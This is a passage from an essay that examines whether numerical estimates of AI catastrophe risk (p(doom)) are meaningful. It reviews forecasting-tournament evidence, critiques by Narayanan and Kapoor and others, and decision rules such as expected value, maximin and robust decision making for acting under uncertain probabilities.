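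On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues excluded the easiest forecasts, near-certain ones made in the last two weeks, and divided the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they looked. Precision helped about equally in all three groups, so the result doesn't come from last-minute forecasts. But even the longest questions involved looking months ahead rather than decades.

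The evidence is also limited because everyone in the tournament gave a number first, and the researchers turned it into a category afterwards. This shows that rounding destroys information, but not whether the same people would have reasoned better or worse if asked for words.

### An hour of training

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, used the same tournaments to test whether people can learn to forecast. They randomly assigned some participants to a training module, lasting less than an hour, that taught them to start with how often similar things had happened before, average independent estimates, adjust for new evidence and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than untrained ones in each of the four years. Chang and colleagues put the improvement at 6% to 11%, though one of their yearly results is 12%.

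The improvement was large for an hour of training, and it lasted through tournaments of about nine months. The experiment is evidence that people who already use numbers can learn to use them better. It can't show whether numbers are better than words, because the untrained forecasters gave numerical probabilities too.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box for each principle they had used. When Chang and colleagues analyzed all the principles together, only comparison classes (reference classes) were associated with significantly better scores. But forecasters chose when to use them, and may have done so on questions where a good comparison was available. Post-mortems were associated with much worse scores, presumably because people write them after a bad forecast. These correlations are therefore a poor guide to what causes accuracy.

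If comparison classes are the most useful part of the training, much of its benefit will be hard to get when estimating p(doom), which has no obvious comparison class.

Training in scenario building may be easier to transfer. In the first year, some participants learned to question their assumptions and work out best and worst cases instead of training in probability. Their scores improved by 11%, against 10% for probability training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and reports that probability training worked better. Its analysis included people who forecast in teams, while Chang and colleagues looked at individuals who had answered more than 30 questions. In both analyses, scenario training was better than none.

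### Effects on decision-makers and analysts

People often object that numbers make guesswork look scientific. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council avoided numerical ratings because, it said, they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this objection on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on a larger group of people recruited online. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to rescue hostages from a compound in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others that there was a 65% chance.

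In one group, 199 officials were less keen to act and more interested in gathering information when they saw numbers instead of words. An illusion of rigor should have had the opposite effect. On a seven-point scale, their average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Numbers also made online participants more cautious. Among the other 208 officials, who read about several operations, support was only 0.1 lower with numbers, which could easily be chance.

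Some of this caution may be due to how the researchers translated words into numbers. They gave the "unlikely" risk of harming civilians as 35%, although people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. They also put the chance that the hostages were there at 65% and the chance of rescuing them if so at 80%, which makes a 52% chance of success. The usual interpretations of "likely" and "very likely" would have made it about 59%. Participants who saw numbers were therefore probably judging a riskier mission than those who saw words.

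The experiment also presented numbers more cautiously than most news coverage does. Both versions warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and rested on incomplete information, and headlines about p(doom) seldom include such a warning. Participants judged the mission, not the analysts, so someone who says "22%" may still seem more expert than someone who says "a serious risk", even if listeners don't become more willing to take risks. Participants who saw numbers felt slightly more confident in their own decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

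Numbers did more harm when people had to produce them. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked 35 questions about foreign affairs, most of them about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap was 11% for online participants. People using percentages gave more answers close to 0% or 100%, and those answers were too often wrong.

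The size of the gap depends on how one interprets the phrases. Under two other interpretations, it shrank to 6% or 8% for officials and 4% or 5% for online participants. The gap also came mostly from the least accurate participants. Among the more accurate half of each group, people who used percentages did not do significantly worse.

This result is compatible with the rounding study because the two measured different things. To compare the groups fairly, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser converted the percentages to the same seven levels as the phrases, which removed any benefit from finer distinctions and left only the harm from overconfidence. In the tournaments, finer distinctions improved most forecasters' accuracy by only a percent or two. An untrained person could therefore lose more from overconfidence than they gain from precision, while a superforecaster would clearly gain.

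Later evidence suggests that using words instead of numbers does little to reduce overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Making every judgment less certain would have improved results for 96% of them. Their biases were similar whether they used words or numbers, and whether the question was about the present or the future. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. These were quick survey answers, and officials may do better when they have time to investigate.

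The officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they too readily believed claims that turned out to be false. Friedman suggests that this may help explain why governments exaggerate threats and expect too much change. Most forecasters of AI progress have recently expected too little change, so the bias Friedman found in military officers may not apply to them, and it may not be a good reason to think that AI researchers' probabilities of catastrophe are too high.

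### Forecasts over decades

Forecasts are less accurate the further ahead the event is, even within a few months. For questions open for at least a month, Mellers and colleagues compared forecasts from the first week with forecasts from the last. Superforecasters' average error fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Untrained people working alone had an average error of 0.26 in the last week, so superforecasters looking at least several weeks ahead were about as accurate as ordinary people looking a few days ahead.

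Evidence over longer periods is scarce. Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and even a precise one may depend on data that nobody collects any more. But Tetlock had kept some numerical forecasts from 1988 and 1997. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them over 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group had also forecast which borders would change.

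On nuclear weapons, specialists clearly beat the other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that always gave the average rate of change, even though it used the true rate for the following 25 years, which no one could have known. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no difference, and error grew with the time horizon about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons.

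This study is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it was small and covered favorable cases. Only 15 participants counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly and have known warning signs, and they describe their approach as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

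The study can't show whether precision helps in forecasts this far ahead, because participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. They were told to write zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%, and as a result 65% of the answers were zero. The specialists did well using a scale that could not distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk.

The questions about nuclear war are closer to p(doom), because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 the specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of such use within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The specialists scored better because no nuclear war followed, but they would have scored worse if one had started in the first ten years. Over 100 years the two groups almost agreed, at 40% and 42%. Even someone who trusted the specialists because of their record would have learned little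 about the next century by asking them.

Forecasters can at least check whether their long-range estimates are consistent with each other. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% each year, independent of other years, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Tetlock and colleagues found that people raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by too little. Nuclear weapons specialists gave estimates closest to the formula.

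The LEAP experts' medians for an AI catastrophe pass a rough version of this test. If the 0.3% risk by 2030 continued at the same annual rate, it would grow to about 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, close to the 2% and 5% they gave. This check would have been impossible if they had called the risk "remote" for all three dates. It doesn't show that they should expect a steady rate, since the danger could rise sharply when AI becomes more capable than people.

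The good reasons to state a number for a one-off event decades away are that other people can understand it and test it for consistency. The accuracy gains from forecasting tournaments don't carry over, because they come from short-term questions on which forecasters could learn from results and often look up base rates. The warning about overconfidence probably still applies, to a p(doom) of 0.01% as much as to one of 99%, since officials were overconfident about both facts and forecasts. It makes sense to argue over whether the risk of extinction is nearer 0.4% or 3%, but no one has shown that people can tell a 3% risk of this kind from a 4% risk.

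## The objection that the numbers have no foundation

Some critics think nobody has grounds for putting the risk at either 0.4% or 3%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They want people to ask the same of anyone who states a p(doom), and they think nobody has a good answer.

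### Past cases, theories and track records

A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no other way, and they argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which accidents they count, which is accurate enough for their business. Political events are harder to estimate. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so, but Tetlock pointed out that forecasters could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents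 that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

Forecasters always have to choose a reference class, even for car insurance, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI risk differs only in degree. But the difference is enormous, because the history of new technologies, none of which has ended humanity, suggests a very low p(doom), while the history of other species after humans arrived suggests a much higher one. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) argues for giving probabilities to one-off events. In it, Alexander starts from the history of technology but adds that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts. He can't work out from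 past cases how much more likely it is.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises don't provide such a theory either, since he had to judge the probability of each one himself.

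The remaining possible foundation is the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the graph, even after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons, they found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

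### Whether a record can show who is right

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a judgment but has usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone with an excellent record on elections would not convince you that aliens were about to land. They also argue that a good record can hide a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score to reliably favor the better forecaster, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

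These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely if the probability is one in a million as if it is 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call such exaggeration undetectable. But their conclusion still holds for p(doom), because nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI.

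A Metaculus employee who replied to the essay argues that short-term records are still some evidence of whom to believe. If a person is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we have less reason to believe them when they call it all hype. This is right about the speed of AI, which experts have predicted better than superforecasters. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer superforecasters if one must use these estimates at all. But accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use the records to decide whom to believe about the danger.

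To get around the problem, the tournament's organizers also tried rewarding people for predicting other participants' forecasts of distant events, on the theory that the best way to guess what careful people will say is to think carefully about the question yourself. This method, called reciprocal scoring, has worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to fail where extra effort brings nobody closer to the truth. Participants in a new tournament could start from the medians of the last one, and their answers would converge without becoming more accurate.

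Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety. These are plausible sources of bias, but the essay deliberately leaves aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk.

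One of their arguments for inflation is weaker. They say that unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a low forecast when the event happens. They put this more accurately in a footnote, where they say that the rule rewards reporting the mean. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, your mean is about 5%. That is the probability of the event given everything you believe, so it isn't exaggerated, even though it is well above what many people would call the middle of the range.

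### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty nobody can measure

Economists had a version of this dispute long before AI. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but a steady share of them do, so the maker can treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such figure, because the decision depends on so many particular circumstances that there aren't enough similar cases to count.

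Knight conceded a good deal to forecasters, however. He insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability and acts on it. He thought that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always put an event in some class if they accept a loose enough resemblance. He even described judging an estimate by its author's record of past judgments in the same field, as forecasting tournaments now do. But he denied that the estimate measures an objective chance. His argument is therefore an objection to a journalist who reports Christiano's 20% as a measured danger, but not to Christiano, who was reporting a belief.

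In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote more bluntly about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention: "We simply do not know." People still have to make decisions, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. They assume that the future will resemble the present, treat current prices as a sound summary of the prospects, and copy what others think. Because these habits have so little basis, Keynes expected opinion to swing suddenly and violently. AI forecasters who defer to one another risk the same swings, since one alarming report can move many of them at once.

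The Metaculus employee's reply cites the site's forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, when about a hundred people had answered, forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by January 28 and 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24. One success doesn't show that the 34% was well calibrated, but the forecasters did respond to evidence about a European war, a subject for which Keynes thought no probability could be calculated. However, they could follow troop movements and diplomacy, and an AI takeover may have no comparable warning signs.

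Only von Mises's objection, that a probability for a single event has no meaning, would rule out every number. Alexander answers it with the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they put the chance that a president will be impeached at 17%, an oil trader who relies on estimates like this will do better over time than one who picks numbers at random. Alexander writes that a critic who still denies that 17% is a probability may call it a "shmrobability", as long as they use it in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities. They argue only that the estimates of AI risk lack support. The Samotsvety example doesn't answer that objection, because the team earned its trust on questions that were later resolved.

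### What one number leaves out

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. You would give heads a 50% chance if you knew a coin was fair, and also if you suspected it was biased but didn't know in which direction. Anyone who wants to know the basis for the 50% can ask.

The difference matters when new evidence arrives. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50% for the fair coin. For the other coin, it is now 11/12, or about 92%, if you started out thinking every possible bias equally likely. Knight saw that people judge an outcome and also how far to trust that judgment, and that their actions depend on both. A government that can wait and learn more would treat a settled estimate of 5% differently from one that next year's research could change to 1% or 30%. Someone who sees only a p(doom) in a headline can't tell which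 kind of estimate it is.

Ignorance doesn't supply a number either, because the answer depends on how one lists the possibilities. Scott Alexander claims in Astral Codex Ten that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If the list is extinction, permanent disempowerment and survival in control, treating each as equally likely gives extinction one-third. A reader commenting on the essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, points out that most arrangements of atoms contain no humans, so complete uncertainty about how atoms will be arranged would make doom very likely. Alexander's practical point still holds, since nobody is completely ignorant about AI. A p(doom) has to come from what people do know, and they may not know enough to choose between 1% and 10%.

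Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, objects to reducing such a situation to one risk figure. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he uses "risk" only where people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He calls it uncertainty when they know the outcomes but not the probabilities, ambiguity when they disagree about what the outcomes are or how to describe them, and ignorance when they know neither the outcomes nor the probabilities. All of these problems affect p(doom), since people disagree about what counts as doom and may not have imagined how it would happen. Stirling wants experts to give several answers and say which assumptions each depends on. The LEAP panel partly does this with its conditional forecasts.

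Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a more practical remedy in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). They would attach to each number its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability and a "pedigree", which records how people arrived at it. A 1% risk from an asteroid and a 1% risk from AI would then look different on the page, because the first pedigree would list astronomical records and the second would list a person's judgment.

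These objections show that exact numbers are unjustified, not that a person who thinks extinction is unlikely but far from impossible is wrong to say "somewhere between 1% and 10%". Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he says the second digit of a superforecaster's 23% is informative. In the rounding study, even superforecasters needed only about 11 probability levels, and the questions were much easier.

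### Why numbers carry authority

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their subtitle that speculation "gets laundered" through pseudo-quantification. People are used to probabilities that come from a sound method, so they trust a number more than the same guess in words. The historian of science Theodore Porter (1996) offers an explanation for this trust in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*. He argues that institutions turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust their experts' judgment. Strict rules of calculation reassure outsiders by leaving the experts little room to favor their friends.

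His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams. A 1936 law allowed it to build flood-control projects only if the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railroads that disliked the projects attacked the Corps's figures and made it explain how it had sampled freight traffic and chosen interest rates. The worst fight was with another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed one agency and President Roosevelt the other, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed uniform rules.

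No such rules exist for p(doom), so the number looks constrained when it wasn't. This makes the charge of laundering plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The experiment on national security officials didn't measure whether numbers made the analysts seem more expert.

A probability can also fail to convey even roughly how worried someone is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather people stated the fears plainly.

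But the Corps's opponents could attack its calculations because it had published them, and published AI forecasts can be challenged in the same way. The Metaculus employee imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The skeptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The other person had expected the attack and barely changes their estimate. The example is meant to show how updates reveal what people believe, but it also reveals that the skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the stated figure. If the skeptic had said "negligible" and then "still very unlikely", nobody could have found the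 mistake.

Surveys also give the numbers the authority of a whole profession. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading it. He told Scientific American that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't describe how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

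The wording effects described earlier support part of this criticism, but the complaint about assumptions applies less to the headline figure of 5%, because the question behind it did not ask people to assume such machines. Grace's main defense is that a survey can at least find out whether AI researchers take the risk seriously, and this doesn't require them to be good at estimating it. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless say that policymakers should ignore aggregate numbers from such surveys.

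### Prediction as an exercise of power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are often attempts to gain power that look like attempts to gain knowledge. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she illustrates this with the story of King Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window. When Louis asked how long the astrologer would live, the astrologer said that he would die three days before the king, so Louis let him live.

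In the podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), Véliz describes predictions using J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, something a person does by speaking, such as marrying a couple or giving an order. "It will rain" can mean "take an umbrella". Forecasts about people can also change what they describe. If a financial agency predicts that a country will get into trouble, investors may flee and cause that trouble. Véliz thinks technology executives who predict universal use of AI are doing something similar, since people who believe them will buy the product.

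In *Prophecy*, another podcast (Véliz and Green, 2026), Véliz applies the argument to extinction. She says that people use existential risk as a trump card to justify anything, and mentions philosophers who have argued for total surveillance to prevent it. A state with that much power might commit mass murder. Her warning applies to any policy whose supporters consider the catastrophe they fear but not the harm the policy could do.

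Her account of prediction fits forecasts of AI's arrival better than forecasts of doom. A company that persuades investors that superintelligence is near will more easily raise the money to build it, whereas a person who publishes a high p(doom) usually hopes that others will act to make it wrong. Amodei's company may gain if people think its technology is powerful and lose if lawmakers respond to his 25% estimate, but we can't tell from these motives whether the estimate is accurate. A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a good reason to ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want people to ask for it even when there is no such interest.

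Véliz says that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going, and prefers those who admit that they don't know. This is too sweeping, given the specialists' records on AI progress and nuclear weapons described earlier. In the same interview, published in May 2026, she says that we are "very far away" from AI much smarter than people. That is also a forecast, but nobody can score it because she gives no date or probability. It already looks less likely to be right than it did in May, now that AI has solved two Millennium problems.

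### What governments should do with the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on p(doom) estimates, but not to researchers publishing them or companies using them, because a democratic government must be able to justify its use of power to the public. If it bans the open release of AI models, people who would have benefited are entitled to a reason, and a forecast of 3% counts as one only if the forecasters can explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. They also want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods, and they praise the 2022 tournament for doing so.

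They see more use for forecasts of milestones such as AI's economic effects, if the question is meaningful. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it was less important than it seemed, because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

The essay's strongest argument is its demand for public reasons, which would hold even if someone's private estimate of 3% happened to be right. Its claim that the burden of proof falls only on those who want restrictions is harder to accept, because people who reasonably fear AI also have to live with the consequences if a government leaves it alone. Several AI Snake Oil readers noticed that the essay calls all estimates of the risk unreliable and then says that restricting AI would probably increase it. One added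 that any choice of priorities reflects a judgment about likelihood, whether or not the person admits it.

Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would cut the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the probability without it is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower. It doesn't need an exact estimate, because the rule is worth its cost at either 0.38% or 3%, but not at one in a million. The government may also reject the rule for reasons unrelated to probability, such as the rights of the people it would restrict.

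The tenth in this example is an assumption, and another reader explains why it would be hard to estimate. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on us until we try to divert it, so astronomers can state the risk if nobody acts. AI companies already work to make their systems do what customers want, so there is no clear case of doing nothing to compare a new law with. Christiano's estimates, for example, assume realistic efforts to prevent disaster, which may already include such a law. To judge the law's benefit, a government would need the probability of disaster both with and without it, which a single p(doom) can't provide.

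## Deciding when the probabilities are uncertain

A government that doesn't know how much a law would reduce the risk still has to decide whether to pass it. AI safety researchers often argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies action, whether or not anyone can measure it. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends part of this argument, although he finds it hard to imagine a realistic way for AI to kill everyone. He says that people who dismiss the danger because nobody can estimate it are confusing what we know with what can happen. Nobody can estimate the probability that synthetic biology will kill us all either, but he thinks we should still take precautions against it.

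Marcus is right that a danger doesn't go away just because we can't measure it. But this is true of every danger nobody can measure, including an alien landing, and it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend. Aryeh Englander, a researcher whom Marcus quotes, adds that people only need a p(doom) to make particular decisions. Someone with a very low p(doom) might oppose any restriction on AI, while someone with a higher one would accept larger sacrifices. Each decision has a cutoff, such as the 0.1% above which the $10 billion safety rule was worth its cost.

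### A threshold of 2%

The standard way to find the cutoff is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 units, and a safety measure that costs 2 units would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. If that probability is 5%, the measure lowers it to 4.5%. The reduction is worth half a percent of 1,000, or 5 units, so the measure is worth its cost. If the probability is 1%, the reduction is worth only 1 unit and the measure isn't worth its cost. The cutoff is a probability of 2%, where the reduction is worth exactly the 2 units the measure costs.

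A government that is confident the risk lies between 3% and 12% can therefore adopt the measure without a more exact estimate. But the medians from the 2022 tournament, about 0.4% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, are on opposite sides of the 2% threshold. If the government is sure that one of these figures is right, it should adopt the measure only if it thinks the experts' figure is at least 62% likely to be the right one, because the weighted average of the two then reaches 2%.

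The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it cuts the risk by a twentieth instead of a tenth, the threshold rises to 4%, and the government should reject the measure even if the experts are right. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 1%.

### Sets of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce deny that a person's evidence always supports a single probability. They would describe the beliefs of someone with poor evidence as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.4% to 3%. Joyce compares such a person to a committee whose members each have an exact credence. If all the members prefer the same option, the person should choose it. If they disagree, Levi's rule permits any option that has the highest expected value according to at least one probability in the set. In the example, the government may adopt or reject the measure. If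 its set ran from 3% to 12%, the government would have to adopt it.

With this approach, people don't have to pretend to know more than the evidence shows, but they get no guidance in the cases where they most need it. Adam Elga objected in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that it also lets people turn down a certain gain. Elga used a pair of bets, but a pair of safeguards works the same way. Suppose the government could save 2.1 units by dropping a safeguard that cuts the risk by a tenth. A week later, it could adopt a different safeguard with the same effect for 1.9 units. Doing both would save 0.2 units and leave it with the same protection. If its set of probabilities runs from 0.4% to 3%, however, it may refuse each offer when it comes. A government with one exact probability would accept at least one of them, because every probability is either below 2.1% or above 1.9%.

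The government could avoid this by planning both choices together, since refusing both is not the best plan under any probability in its set. Elga replies that the second choice would then depend on an offer that is gone and no longer affects any cost or benefit. He concludes that rational people should have exact probabilities, but his argument doesn't help them find the right ones. For the sake of consistency, a government could settle on 1.7% and reject the measure or settle on 2.3% and adopt it, but it couldn't give a reason for its choice either way.

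### Planning for the worst

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more definite rule in 1989, called maximin expected utility. Under this rule, people consider a set of probabilities, find each option's lowest expected value across the set, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. This explains why most people would rather bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever color wins. No single probability can explain this preference, because if red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, black must be more than 50% likely.

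For the government, the worst probability in the set is 3% whether or not it adopts the measure. At that probability, its expected loss is 30 units if it does nothing and 29 if it adopts the measure (27 plus the measure's cost of 2), so it should adopt the measure. Here the rule amounts to using the highest probability in the set. One expert who estimates 3% therefore outweighs any number who estimate 0.4%, and whoever decides which experts are credible effectively decides the policy.

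A government that ignored probabilities and compared only the worst outcomes would reject the measure, because if the catastrophe happened anyway, the total loss would be 1,002 units instead of 1,000. By this reasoning, it would never pay for anything that made a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

Many people who worry about AI appeal instead to the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. This is close to Marcus's view, and it rules out one bad excuse for inaction. But to decide whether the measure in the example is cost-effective, the government still has to judge whether the risk exceeds 2%. Stricter versions bar developers from going ahead until they have shown that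 their technology is safe. A government that followed one of these would skip the calculation and might well ban advanced AI, which would cost far more than 2 units.

Precaution can also count against a safety measure. Restrictions on AI might delay new medicines or let less careful developers take the lead, and nobody can prove that they won't. Suppose the government thinks the measure could raise the risk by a twentieth instead of cutting it by a tenth. In the worst case, adopting the measure means a 3.15% risk and an expected loss of 33.5 units, including the measure's cost, compared with 30 for doing nothing. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the government should then reject the measure, even though it hasn't estimated how likely the bad effect is.

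### Looking for robust options and buying information

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed another approach, robust decision making, for problems such as climate policy and water supply. Analysts start with a proposed plan and calculate how it would perform under many assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it does badly and try to improve it. They often measure performance by regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best one available.

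In the example, adopting the measure leaves the government 1.6 units worse off if the risk is 0.4%, and rejecting it forgoes a net gain of 1 unit if the risk is 3%. An analyst would look for a better option. Suppose a smaller version of the measure costs a tenth as much and cuts the risk by 3%. The table shows how many units each version gains compared with doing nothing.

| Probability of catastrophe | Full measure | Smaller version |
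|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −1.6 | −0.08 |
| 3% | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| 12% | +10.0 | +3.4 |

For risks between 0.4% and 3%, the smaller version is at most 0.3 units worse than the best choice, so the government can adopt it without deciding whom to believe. But if the risk could be as high as 12%, the smaller version might be 6.6 units worse than the full one. The analysts therefore still have to decide which probabilities to take seriously, even if they don't agree on a single one.

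The government could also pay for information before it decides. Suppose it thinks 0.4% and 3% are equally likely to be right. The average is 1.7%, so it would reject the measure. A study that showed which figure was correct would have a 50% chance of pointing to 3%, in which case the government would adopt the measure and gain 1 unit. The study is therefore worth up to half a unit, a quarter of the cost of the measure. If the two figures were 3% and 12%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would adopt the measure either way.

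Englander builds a procedure on this idea in a comment on Marcus's essay. You first work out roughly which probabilities would change your decision, then collect expert opinions and models to find a plausible range. If the whole range lies on one side of the cutoff, you stop. Otherwise you ask whether more research would be worth the money. If it would, you break the problem into smaller questions and repeat the process for each. Englander looks especially for questions that underlie experts' wider disagreements, but reports that it is often very hard to work out where experts actually disagree. Choosing the cutoffs is also difficult, and he was still working through the literature on it.

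Information may also come too late. If a year's delay meant that the measure would cut the risk by only a twentieth, the measure would be worth 1.5 units at a risk of 3%, which is less than its cost. A year-long study would then have no value, even if it showed that the experts had been right.

### Tiny probabilities and unknown effects

Some people think extinction would be far worse than any other disaster because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. If the government valued avoiding it at a billion units instead of a thousand and the measure still cost 2, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.000002%. Almost any story about the end of the world could then justify spending money. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists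 makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. They think the idea strongly influences the AI safety community.

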